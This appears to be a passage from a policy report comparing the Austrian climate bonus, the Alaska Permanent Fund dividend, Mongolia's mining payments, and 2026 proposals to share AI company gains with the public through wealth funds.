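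Penalty and reward would also give opponents new arguments. They could call it a fine on rural drivers and large families, or object to the government keeping a record of what people buy. Most respondents believed that their own emissions were below average, and nobody gave them an estimate that might have contradicted this. Many were probably right, but campaigners would tell people that they were the ones who would pay, and in France people who received similar bad news mostly believed it.

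Repeating the messages experiment with Vora's two policies would be a fairly cheap way to find out. Until then, a government should expect little from a new name or a few more sentences of explanation. A popular use for the revenue can add ten or twenty points to support for a proposal, though much of that gain may disappear once opponents respond. Larger gains seem possible if people receive their money before they pay, or if they never have to weigh a visible cost against a payment they tend to overlook. Both require changing how the money moves, and the evidence for them comes from people judging proposals rather than living with a levy.

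## Austria: the rebate was abolished and the tax stayed

In 2022 Austria introduced a national carbon price and gave every adult €500. The treasury received no cash from the new price that year, according to finance minister Markus Marterbauer (2026). For the next two years people received a smaller payment, usually by bank transfer. In January 2025 the carbon price rose on schedule from €45 to €55 per tonne, and a few months later parliament abolished the payment.

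A coalition of the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) and the Greens created a payment called the Klimabonus, or climate bonus, to compensate people for the carbon price on petrol, diesel, heating oil, gas and other fuels.

### A yearly payment by bank transfer

Almost everyone whose main home had been in Austria for at least six months of the year qualified, including foreign citizens living there legally. Children got half the adult amount, and nobody had to apply. The climate ministry transferred the money directly in more than 90 percent of cases, according to Rat für Nachhaltige Entwicklung's *Regionales Klimageld in Deutschland* (2025), a study for a German government advisory council. The rest received vouchers by post, which they could spend in shops or exchange for cash. Administration cost only 0.6 percent of the sum paid out.

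From 2023 the amount also depended on access to public transport. *Compensating and Supporting Citizens for Higher Energy Prices Due to Carbon Pricing* (Doda, Laroche-Theune and Wenzel, 2025) lists four levels for adults in 2024: €145, €195, €245 and €290. Residents of much of Vienna got the lowest amount, and residents of rural areas with only basic public transport got the highest. People who could not use public transport because of a disability also got the highest amount, wherever they lived.

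The table uses figures from Eisl and Nguyen (2025), in *How to make the ETS2 socially acceptable*.

| Year | Carbon price per tonne | Payment per adult | Carbon revenue | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €30, from October | €500 | €0.27 billion | €4.07 billion |
| 2023 | €32.50 | €110 to €220 | €1.05 billion | €1.47 billion |
| 2024 | €45 | €145 to €290 | €1.4 billion | €1.96 billion |

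The 2022 payment was so large because energy prices had jumped. The government had planned to pay €100 to €200, but raised this to €250 for everyone and added another €250 as inflation relief. Even in the two calmer years that followed, it paid out about €1.40 for every euro the carbon price raised.

The payment was meant to rise with the carbon price. In May 2024 a speaker in the Austrian Parliament complained that this would cost about €600 million more that year and that the budget included none of that money. Falling emissions could hold the payment down by reducing revenue. The Green politician Jakob Schwarz (2024) explained that the basic amount would have been €150 instead of €145 if emissions had not fallen by 5 percent.

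### Rival coalitions agree on the same saving

Austria elected a new parliament in September 2024. That year's budget deficit reached 4.7 percent of national income, above the European Union's 3 percent limit, so the next government would have to find savings.

The People's Party first negotiated with the Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the liberal NEOS. When those talks collapsed in early January 2025, it turned to the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ), which had won the election and had campaigned against both the carbon price and the Klimabonus. The two parties soon agreed to abolish the Klimabonus. Vienna.at's *Two Federal States Most Affected by Climate Bonus Cancellation* (2025) reported that the tax's future was unclear and noted that keeping it would in effect be a tax increase.

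Those talks failed too, and the original three parties tried again. According to Eisl and Nguyen, the parties had wanted to reform the Klimabonus but decided to abolish it as the budget forecasts worsened. Abolishing it accounted for about a third of the €6.3 billion in savings planned for 2025. The new government took office in March, and parliament later amended the law so that 2024 was the last year for which anyone could receive the payment.

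By then, four of the five parties in parliament had at some point agreed to end the Klimabonus. In a debate on 22 January, Leonore Gewessler (2025), the Green politician who had run the scheme as climate minister, called the plan to end it "a tax increase through the back door". The leader of NEOS interjected that Gewessler's party would have abolished the payment too. That month the Social Democrats' budget spokesman, Jan Krainer, criticised the FPÖ and the People's Party for relying on "mass taxes" such as the abolition of the Klimabonus, Vienna.at reported. In March, with his own party in government, he interrupted Gewessler to say that the money for her climate budget had never existed, calling it an uncovered cheque.

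### One family before and after

A hypothetical couple with two children live in a rural area that qualified for the highest payment. They burn about 1,500 litres of heating oil and 1,700 litres of petrol a year, which release roughly 8 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The table leaves out sales tax and the effect of the carbon price on other goods.

| | 2024 | 2025, if the payment had risen with the price | 2025, as it happened |
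|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price per tonne | €45 | €55 | €55 |
| Cost of the levy | €360 | €440 | €440 |
| Klimabonus | €870 | about €1,060 | €0 |
| Net gain | +€510 | about +€620 | −€440 |

The family was €950 worse off than the year before. Only €80 of that came from the higher carbon price, and the rest was the lost payment. A family of the same size in central Vienna, with no car and a flat on district heating, would have lost €435 even though it paid very little of the levy directly.

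Losing the rebate takes a larger share of a small income, and *Im Verteilungscheck Sparpaket 2025* (Achleitner, Jüngling and colleagues, 2025) found that its abolition hit poorer households harder. In a study of the province of Styria, Judith Köberl of Joanneum Research found that carbon pricing raised the cost of living about twice as much for poor households with high energy bills as for the average household. Köberl thinks the government should at least have kept paying the rebate to vulnerable groups, which would still have saved money, according to Vienna.at's *Who the Abolition of the Climate Bonus Affects the Most*.

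### Why a visible payment did not protect itself

The Klimabonus was far easier to notice than Switzerland's insurance discount. Most people received it as a separate deposit once a year, and its name mentioned the climate. Its connection to the carbon price was less clear, because the first and largest payment was mostly relief from high energy prices and inflation. Eisl and Nguyen think this lack of clarity probably made the scheme less acceptable.

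Few Austrians seem to have been attached to the Klimabonus. In a survey published at the end of 2024, which Eisl and Nguyen cite, 41 percent wanted the payment to take more account of people's social circumstances, 36 percent wanted to abolish it and 13 percent wanted to use the money for something else. At most about one in ten wanted to keep it as it was. Only 4 percent chose it as the outgoing government's best measure, compared with 38 percent for ending the automatic rise in income tax through inflation and 21 percent for a cheap annual public transport ticket. Choosing a best measure is a hard test of support, because people could like the Klimabonus and still prefer something else. The answers about the payment's future show that politicians could abolish it without defying most voters, but also that no majority demanded abolition.

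Polls about the carbon price provide less evidence about the payment. Support for introducing the price fell from 45 percent in 2021 to 35 percent in September 2022, during the energy crisis, according to Gallup surveys cited by the Rat für Nachhaltige Entwicklung. In a later survey, 42 percent supported raising the price and the Klimabonus together. The study found no comprehensive research on how the payment affected acceptance of the carbon price.

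Politicians often objected that the money also went to people who did not need it. The previous government had responded in 2024 by making the payment taxable for people with taxable incomes above €66,612. The regional differences also caused resentment, and one speaker in the Austrian Parliament called them a "regional lottery" in which a postcode mattered more than need. In March 2025 even the Greens, the payment's main defenders, proposed a "clever and socially fair adjustment" of it in a parliamentary motion. But these were reasons to change the payment, and a new government that mainly objected to paying the rich could have limited it to the poor.

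The government could also have cut the payment to match carbon revenue. Before abolition, forecasts for 2025 put the cost of the Klimabonus at €2.0 to €2.3 billion and carbon revenue at €1.7 billion. Ending the overpayment would have saved €300 million to €600 million. The overpayment made it easy to accuse the previous government of excessive subsidies, but most of the saving from abolition came from keeping carbon revenue that the state had promised to return.

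No law tied the carbon revenue to the payment, so the government could abolish the payment and keep the tax. Marterbauer told parliament that the revenue was not earmarked and went entirely into the general budget. The levy and the payment also had separate laws. The finance ministry collected the money and the climate ministry paid it out, so the Klimabonus appeared in the accounts as a large item of climate spending, and critics could judge it as a climate subsidy. In a March 2026 debate in the Austrian Parliament, one speaker said that it had cost €2 billion and saved "0 tonnes" of carbon dioxide. Emissions savings are a poor test of a rebate that was meant to make the carbon price bearable, since the price itself was supposed to reduce emissions. A Green member made much the same point in the debate.

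The budget explains the decision better than public opinion does. On the forecasts for 2025, the government had three choices:

| Decision | Improvement in the 2025 budget |
|---|---|
| Abolish the carbon price and the payment | €0.3 to €0.6 billion |
| Cut the payment to match the revenue | €0.3 to €0.6 billion |
| Abolish the payment and keep the carbon price | €2.0 to €2.3 billion |

Abolishing the payment also counted as a spending cut. Gewessler accused the People's Party of breaking its election promise of no new taxes, but the party could deny that it had introduced one. The alternatives were likely to meet stronger resistance. In June 2025 a speaker in the Austrian Parliament said people rightly expected no noticeable cuts to pensions, health or education.

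Voters had some influence, since the FPÖ won the election after campaigning against the scheme. But the FPÖ had also opposed the tax, and its voters got a higher carbon price with no rebate. In Canada, where the public was angry about the charge, the government ended both the charge and the rebate. A finance ministry short of money, by contrast, would rather cut the rebate and keep the tax, because it needs the revenue.

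Eisl and Nguyen recommend putting carbon revenue into a dedicated fund that can pay only for compensation and green investment. Such a fund would have forced Austria's government to change the rules on the revenue before using it to reduce the deficit. It would not have guaranteed a payment, because the government could still have spent all the money on green investment. A later parliament can also change such rules. Even in Alaska, which has a large public wealth fund, politicians have paid reduced dividends.

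Germany had a dedicated fund but never paid a dividend from it. Its national carbon price began in 2021, and the Social Democrats, Greens and liberals who formed a government that year promised a payment called the Klimageld. The revenue went into a climate fund that also paid for many subsidies and, from 2022, for the renewable electricity support that consumers had previously financed through their bills. That support alone cost €18.5 billion in 2024, more than the roughly €13 billion that the carbon price raised. In late 2023 the Constitutional Court blocked the transfer of €60 billion in borrowing rights to the fund, which left even less money for a dividend. The state also had no system for paying every resident until 2025. The economy minister, Robert Habeck, argued that lower electricity bills had already served the Klimageld's purpose. *Mehr Klarheit schaffen*, by Bohmann, Felder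 and colleagues, reports that only about half of adults favoured returning 80 percent of the revenue in equal payments. *Abkehr vom Klimageld* (Fischer and Henger, 2025) notes that the government that took office in 2025 left the Klimageld out of its coalition agreement and promised cheaper electricity.

### The tax without the payment

The Austrian government offered commuters partial compensation through a tax credit from 2026. The economist Thomas Leoni said at an online press conference, reported by Vienna.at, that the credit was badly targeted and would not offset higher heating and housing costs. Eisl and Nguyen say the planned relief is in practice a fossil fuel subsidy, since it also helps people who drive petrol and diesel cars.

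Austria also has money available from the EU's Social Climate Fund. FPÖ's *Auf Klimagesetz geeinigt, Finanzierung im Blindflug* (2026), an opposition press release based on ministers' answers in parliament, puts it at about €103 million a year, including the national contribution. That is about 5% of what the Klimabonus paid out in 2024. In October 2026 the government announced a €770 million plan for buildings and transport, according to Heute's *770 Millionen €* (2026).

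The carbon tax brought in €1.42 billion in 2025, and the finance ministry expects more than €1.6 billion in both 2026 and 2027. Eisl and Nguyen warn that the tax is now easier to attack. The FPÖ proposed abolishing it in March 2025, and complained in August 2026 that the tax remained, the Klimabonus was gone and the finance minister was keeping the billions. But any government that repealed the tax would have to replace the revenue.

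The tax has so far survived without the rebate, but this is a short and unusual test. A new EU emissions market for heating and road fuels is due to start in 2028, so repealing Austria's own carbon tax would probably lower costs for drivers and households only temporarily.

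## Alaska and Mongolia: dividends paid from oil and mining revenue

Alaska has paid its residents an equal dividend every year since 1982. Unlike the carbon schemes, it charges them no visible levy, because the money comes from a public wealth fund that the state built from oil revenue. Supporters of an AI dividend cite Alaska more than any other precedent. Mongolia also paid every citizen a share of its mining wealth, but it relied heavily on borrowing and stopped after less than two and a half years.

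### How Alaska's dividend works

Oil companies pay Alaska rents and royalties for the right to extract the state's oil. In 1976, when people expected a surge in oil revenue, voters approved an amendment to the state constitution that puts at least a quarter of this and other mineral revenue into the Permanent Fund. The state may invest this money, the principal, but cannot spend it without another constitutional amendment. According to *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017), the state supreme court's opinion in a later lawsuit over the dividend, Governor Jay Hammond proposed the fund to save for future generations and curb wasteful spending.

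The amendment leaves the fund's income to the legislature and does not guarantee a dividend. In 1980, the legislature decided to pay larger dividends to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the constitutional right to equal protection, so the first payments, in 1982, were $1,000 for everyone.

State law contains a formula for the dividend:

dividend = ½ × 21% × (the fund's total net income over the last five years) ÷ number of eligible residents

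This is slightly more than half of an average year's income. For 2016 the formula produced an estimated $1.362 billion, which implies the fund had been earning about $2.6 billion a year. Because the formula covers five years, a single year with no income would reduce the payout by only about a fifth. The law also caps the payout at what the fund has earned and not yet spent, so the state does not have to borrow to pay it.

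Unlike a carbon tax, royalties do not appear on fuel bills, so Alaskans can regard nearly the whole dividend as net gain. They can more easily overlook the cost, which is that the state cannot use the same money to fund schools or keep taxes down.

Alaskans are likely to notice the dividend because they apply for it every year, the state announces the amount in September, and most of the money arrives in October. It can also be a substantial sum for a family. Fortune (2025) described a mother with two sons whose three payments of $1,000 would cover a $2,600 bill and leave some money for the boys.

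### Would Alaskans pay taxes to keep it?

A polling firm interviewed 1,004 Alaska voters by telephone about the dividend in spring 2017. Harstad's *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (2017) reports that 40 percent said it had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives over the past five years, while 20 percent said it had made little or none. Ninety percent approved of paying every full-time resident, and 74 percent approved of paying millionaires too.

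Some of the questions repeated a University of Alaska survey from May 1984, less than two years after the first payment. The last row of the table uses figures from the Economic Security Project's *What a New Survey from Alaska Can Teach Us about Public Support* (2017).

| | 1984 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that residents, as owners of the fund, are entitled to an equal share of its earnings | 78% | 84% |
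| Agreed that dividends are an important source of income for people in their community | 48% | 79% |
| Would rather keep the dividend and pay income tax than end it and pay none | 29% | 64% |

The Economic Security Project, which was set up to study basic income, paid for the 2017 survey. The pollsters interviewed extra low-income people and Alaska Natives, and they surveyed voters, whereas the 1984 survey covered adults. These are reasons for caution, but they are unlikely to explain a rise of 35 points. Even among households with incomes over $100,000, 58 percent preferred the income tax, according to BIEN (2017), a network that promotes discussion of basic income.

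The survey also asked whether the state should halve the dividend or raise a particular tax. Voters preferred every tax on the list to halving the dividend. They favoured cutting tax credits for oil companies by about four to one, and an income tax on people earning over $500,000 by about two to one. A sales tax, which nearly everyone would pay, also won by about two to one. A higher fuel tax and an income tax starting at $100,000 each won by only about four to three.

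These questions offered only two choices, and voters often reject both when they can. *Oil Taxes, Rural Subsistence, Public School Funding*, by Katz-Brown, reports on a March 2025 poll in which Data for Progress, a polling and research group, asked 1,008 likely voters about several ways to deal with a budget deficit. Respondents opposed a state income tax by 37 points and a dividend of $1,000 or less by 23 points, and only 39 percent supported a sales tax. Higher taxes on oil companies were the one option with majority support, at 61 percent.

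Neither survey is necessarily a better measure of opinion. The 2017 questions show what people would give up for the dividend if they had to choose. Voters would rather have someone else pay, as the 2025 questions show, so a politician might avoid making them choose. The legislature has never had to put the exact choice from the 2017 survey to them.

Alaskans' attachment to the dividend also depends on what they would get instead. If the state had another $100 million to spend, 54 percent of the 2025 respondents would prefer to put it into schools and 38 percent into larger dividends. After the 2018 election, 53 percent opposed using some of their dividend to pay for government, according to Must Read Alaska's *Alaskans still guarded about economy, survey shows*. But in a May 2019 poll, *Alaska Public Policy Issues* (2019), 52 percent agreed that using part of the dividend would do far less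 harm than the governor's budget cuts.

### The 2016 veto and the court case

Alaska's budget depended heavily on oil, and when oil prices fell, the state ran a multibillion-dollar deficit. In May 2016 the legislature approved the $1.362 billion for dividends that the formula required. In June Governor Bill Walker used a line-item veto to cut the sum to $695.65 million, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,052. Bohrer (2017) reported in *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker’s veto of PFD funds* that Walker made the cut after lawmakers had failed to agree on a plan to close the deficit. According to the Associated Press (2017), he called it by far his most difficult decision as governor but said it was necessary to ensure future dividends.

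The legislature could have overturned the veto with a three-quarters majority. It met in July but did not hold a vote. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators then sued. They argued that the dividend law moved money out of the fund automatically, so the legislature did not need to approve the transfer each year and the governor had nothing to veto.

The case depended on another part of Alaska's constitution, which forbids the state from reserving revenue for a particular purpose. The people who wrote the constitution wanted every programme to compete for money each year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for mineral revenue going into the Permanent Fund. Wielechowski argued that the exception also covered income coming out of the fund, because the amendment sends that income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and the dividend formula was such a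 law.

The court rejected this argument in August 2017. Winfree found nothing in the amendment's wording, the legislative debates or the 1976 newspaper coverage to suggest that lawmakers or voters meant to exempt the fund's income. The legislature had approved the transfer every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this constitutional problem. Unless voters amended the constitution again, the dividend would have to "compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

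The constitution therefore protects the fund but not the dividend. A governor or legislature must win a statewide vote to spend the principal, but either can shrink the dividend through the budget, even though the dividend formula is still in state law.

Many Alaskans had expected the dividend to protect the fund. *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Program*, a paper from the University of Alaska's Institute of Social and Economic Research, reports that the payments created a strong constituency for defending the fund, and that many people considered this the main reason for the fund's success. Carbon campaigners hoped for this kind of policy feedback. The fund grew from $52.8 billion in 2017 to $86.3 billion by February 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026), but the dividend did not grow with it.

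### A yearly contest with public services

The legislature has set the dividend in the budget since the veto, beginning with the 2017 payment (Hughes, *PFD amount announced*, 2017). The 2024 figure in the table comes from the Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702* and the 2026 figure from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The figures are not adjusted for inflation.

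| Year | Payment per person | |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First dividend |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Highest up to that time |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Halved by the governor's veto |
| 2017 | $1,100 | Set by the legislature |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Includes $298 in energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Same as in 1982 |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 in energy relief |

Alaska's 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest ever after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people qualified in 2026 and that the first payments went out on 1 October.

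The conflict between paying dividends and funding state services has grown because the fund now pays for much of the state government. Each year the state can withdraw 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years to cover both, and this withdrawal supplies more than 60 percent of the revenue that lawmakers can spend as they choose, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026).

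The dividend and state services compete directly for the fund's money. A fund with an average value of $80 billion would supply $4 billion a year. The 2025 dividend of $1,000 per person was expected to cost $685 million, about a sixth of that, making it the state's third-largest expense after its education and health departments, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). At the same rate, Dunleavy's $3,900 dividend would have cost about $2.7 billion, more than the $2.5 billion cost of the two departments combined.

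Dunleavy has tried to restore larger dividends since before he became governor. As a state senator in January 2017, he asked the legislature's lawyers about two bills to pay back the vetoed half, according to Martin's 2017 memo, *Supplemental dividend appropriation bills*. He won the governorship in 2018, and his first budget combined a full dividend with $1.6 billion in spending cuts, according to the Peninsula Clarion. He also proposed guaranteeing the dividend in the constitution, which 54 percent of voters supported in the poll taken after that election.

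But in 2021, when he proposed splitting the yearly withdrawal equally between dividends and services, 54 percent opposed the plan in a poll reported by The Cordova Times. In the $4 billion example, the plan would have paid each person about $2,900 and left $2 billion for everything else the fund supports, about one and a half times what the education department costs. Voters liked the principle of a guarantee more than they liked a guarantee set at that level.

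Alaska's politicians have evidently found it easier to reduce the dividend than to abolish it. The Juneau Empire points out that since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger payments in election years than in other years. This suggests that they think voters notice. The pattern continued in 2026, an election year. But cutting the dividend is also one of the easiest ways for the state to find money. The *Fiscal Planning Model* (2026), an official projection from January, includes smaller dividends as one way to avoid deficits.

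Austria abolished its payment under similar budget pressure. Alaska's dividend had existed for 34 years by the time of the veto, and people thought of it as theirs. Public attachment plausibly prevented its abolition, but did not preserve its size. As in Austria, cuts hit poorer households harder. In an advocate's column, *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, Keithley (2026) argues that using the dividend to fund government makes it harder for middle- and lower-income families to pay their bills.

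### Mongolia: election promises and borrowed money

In Mongolia, politicians promised the payments before the country had the money. The economy depends on copper, gold and coal, and in the 2000s rising prices and plans for huge new mines led people to expect great wealth. In the 2008 election campaign, the Democratic Party promised every citizen 1 million tugriks, about $855. The prime minister, who led the rival Mongolian People's Revolutionary Party, said the country could not afford it, but shortly afterwards his own party promised 1.5 million tugriks.

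Neither party explained how it would pay. Yeung and Howes (2015) calculate in *Resources-to-Cash* that the larger promise would have cost the equivalent of 65 percent of Mongolia's national income in 2008. The two parties formed a coalition and adopted that promise as government policy.

Copper prices then crashed, and the government needed an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which required it to end payments not aimed at the poor. When prices recovered in late 2009, parliament created the Human Development Fund anyway. The law gave the fund mining dividends and royalties, but also allowed it to use loans and advance payments from mining companies. The fund began paying all citizens in February 2010.

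| Period | Payment to each citizen |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 120,000 tugriks in total (about $89) |
| January 2011 to June 2012 | 21,000 tugriks a month (about $17) |

These payments total about 500,000 tugriks, a third of what the parties had promised. The government agreed to provide the rest as benefits such as tuition fees and housing deposits.

The fund could not afford even these amounts. In 2010 the cash payments cost 324 billion tugriks, almost twice what the fund received from mining. In 2011 the fund spent almost 800 billion and took in about 300 billion from dividends and taxes. Although the economy grew by 17.3 percent that year, the two largest mining projects had stalled, and the income politicians had counted on was not arriving. In 2012 the government took $310 million from the state-owned company that ran one of the projects, leaving the company technically insolvent.

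The payments helped people while they lasted. Yeung and Howes estimate that 33.7 percent of Mongolians were poor in 2011, and that 47.1 percent would have been without the money. The payments increased what the poorest tenth could spend by 70 percent. These estimates assume that people spent all the money and would have earned the same without it, and they exclude any price increases the payments caused.

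They also leave out the debt. Yeung and Howes, using figures from a 2013 IMF report, put the government's external debt at 30.8 percent of national income in 2010 and 48.3 percent in 2012. The dividend caused only part of that rise. Mongolia also sold $1.5 billion of bonds abroad in 2012, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons from Mongolia's Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*. A more direct measure is the debt connected with the fund, which came to about 1 trillion tugriks, or 6 percent of national income, by 2015. In 2014 only about half of the fund's spending went to cash payments, and most of the rest went to servicing its debts.

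Many Mongolians defended the payments at first. They protested whenever the money was late, and in April 2010 they forced the government to commit to a timetable. But direct payments were never the public's first choice. In regular polls of 1,200 people about how to use the country's mining wealth, the share who chose them fell from a peak of about 20 percent to about 10 percent by 2014. State investment and long-term social spending were each about four times as popular.

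In 2014 interviews and focus groups, people told Yeung and Howes that the payments had been unaffordable, that they should have gone only to the poor, or that some recipients had spent them on alcohol. These comments suggest why support fell, but the focus groups had only 42 participants, so they don't show how common each reason was. Some wealthier people had not bothered to collect the money, while for the poorest it had become a main source of income.

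In December 2011 Mongolia's parliament banned election promises of mining-funded cash, and both main parties signed agreements to observe the ban. The universal payments ended in June 2012. In October 2012 the government brought back a monthly payment for children, which the fund also financed.

### Ownership, timing and size

Alaskans justify their dividend mainly as their share of wealth the public owns, much as Americans regard Social Security as something they have earned. When asked why the state should protect the dividend, they rate arguments about fairness and equal treatment highly. Public ownership is easy to accept for oil because the state's claim to it is familiar and people can see companies taking it out of the ground.

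But the 1984 survey suggests that ownership is not enough to make people defend a payment. That year, 78 percent believed they were entitled to an equal share, yet only 29 percent would have paid income tax to keep the payments. The belief in ownership hardly changed over the next 33 years, while willingness to pay more than doubled. Decades of payments are a plausible reason for the increase, though the state's economy and population also changed. Mongolians could also claim ownership of their country's minerals, but most still preferred to spend the money on something else.

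Alaska pays dividends only from income its fund has already earned, which prevents the kind of borrowing that ruined Mongolia's scheme. The drawback is that the payments start very small. If Mongolia had invested the roughly 300 billion tugriks its fund received in 2011 and paid out 5 percent a year, each citizen would have received about 5,300 tugriks, or $4, a year. The government instead paid each of them 252,000 tugriks. A party that has promised people a share of a boom will find it hard to offer them $4 and ask them to wait for more, and people who are already losing income may be unable to wait.

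The yearly payment date also helps Alaskans notice what they are getting, while opponents have no matching date on which to point to a levy. But because the dividend is a single figure announced once a year, politicians can easily raise it before an election and lower it afterwards.

Some of the 2026 proposals for AI funds take Alaska as their model, but the state's small population makes its dividend hard to copy on a national scale. The fund holds roughly $144,000 for each person who received a dividend in 2026. A country of 340 million people would need almost $50 trillion to match that. Alaska also built its fund from royalties on oil sold mostly outside the state. In a large economy, many people who receive the dividend would also be customers of the companies paying the levy, and higher prices could offset part of what they received.

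## Proposals of 2026 to share AI gains with the public

Alaska owned the oil under its land, so companies had to pay to extract it. But AI models and data centres belong to private shareholders, so a government that wants to pay an AI dividend must first obtain shares or money from them. In 2026 politicians and AI executives suggested several ways to do this, including compulsory transfers of shares, voluntary gifts of shares, and taxes on profits or on the use of AI. At mid-2026 valuations, the best-known American proposals would pay each person between about $5 and just over $1,000 a year.

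### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and put the proceeds in a sovereign wealth fund, a public wealth fund that belongs to a national government. In a speech in the Congressional Record, Sanders said he wanted to tax the companies' stock rather than their profits, and called the stock "far more valuable".

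The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require each company to issue new shares to the Treasury until it held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, they would have to pay within 90 days of enactment, and younger companies would pay when they reached the same size. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business, and the public would receive shares only in the AI part.

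Sanders wants the public to have control as well as money. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many company directors as those shares allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment ahead of profit.

Sanders justifies the tax much as Alaskans justify their dividend, by arguing that the wealth comes from something the public owns. The bill describes AI as a "public resource" built from people's books, songs, computer code and conversations. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, made a similar argument for an AI dividend. If companies were going to use people's intellectual property, he said, "then we want our royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*).

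Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. An annual payout of 5 percent could give everyone in America more than $1,000.

But the bill does not guarantee that payment. It only authorises Congress to take 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, and Congress must then pass a separate appropriation to provide the money. The bill would also let Congress divide the money as it liked between direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing. If half went to services, the payment would be about $515. A later Congress could stop the payments by leaving them out of the budget, while the Treasury kept every share. Alaska's legislature has the same power over its dividend, and Austria's government kept its carbon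 tax after abolishing the rebate.

Raising the cash for the payments is another difficulty. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and companies that lose money or reinvest their earnings pay shareholders little or nothing. The bill's payout rules do not require the fund to sell shares, but if company dividends fell short, Congress would have to pay people less, let the fund sell shares or find the money elsewhere. If the fund sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake in the companies would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years.

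Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. According to BillTrack50, it had one sponsor and no recorded action after it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

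### OpenAI's fund and Altman's offer

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, in a plan that Gardels quotes at length in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and the wider range of firms that adopt AI, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open who would finance it. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

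Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once suggested an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the market value of every company above a certain size, payable in shares. In 2026 he offered the US government 5 percent of OpenAI and wanted other AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, to give similar stakes, though it was unclear whether any of them would agree (Quartz, 2026). The shares would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's. In July the talks were still very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

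The table shows what these stakes would pay if a fund distributed 4 percent of its value each year, slightly less than Sanders's 5 percent. For the Sanders fund, 4 percent of $7 trillion is $280 billion, or about $820 for each of 340 million people. The OpenAI figure uses the $852 billion valuation reported in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*.

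| Public stake | Value of the stake | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of all companies under the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $820 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $82 |
| 1% of the same companies | $140 billion | $16 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.6 billion | $5 |

Even the $82 figure overstates Altman's offer, because the Sanders bill also covers companies that make chips or run data centres, while Altman was mainly thinking of AI developers. If only OpenAI took part, a family of four would receive $20 a year.

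Under Altman's older idea of an annual tax, the fund would start small and grow much larger. If the companies under the Sanders bill paid the tax in new shares, the fund kept them all, and valuations did not change, the fund would own 2.5 percent of the companies after one year, 22 percent after ten and about half after 27. A 4 percent payout would give each person about $41 after the first year and $370 after ten. The fund would take decades to reach the stake Sanders wants within 90 days, but investors would have far longer to adjust.

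### Trump's partnership with the public

President Donald Trump took up the idea of public stakes in AI companies in June 2026. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that he told reporters the idea would make the American people partners in the AI revolution and "make 'em rich", and that people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1 to 5 percent. A 5 percent stake would not make many people rich, because the companies' combined value would have to grow roughly twelvefold before the stake paid each person $1,000 a year.

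Trump also expected a political benefit. According to Semafor, he said that if Americans shared in the success of AI, "they're going to like it better". Campaigners for carbon dividends had similarly hoped that the payments would make carbon taxes more popular.

Trump did not settle what people would receive. The Next Web reported that he had mentioned sending company dividends to Americans, but according to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred equity to cash payouts. The White House had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

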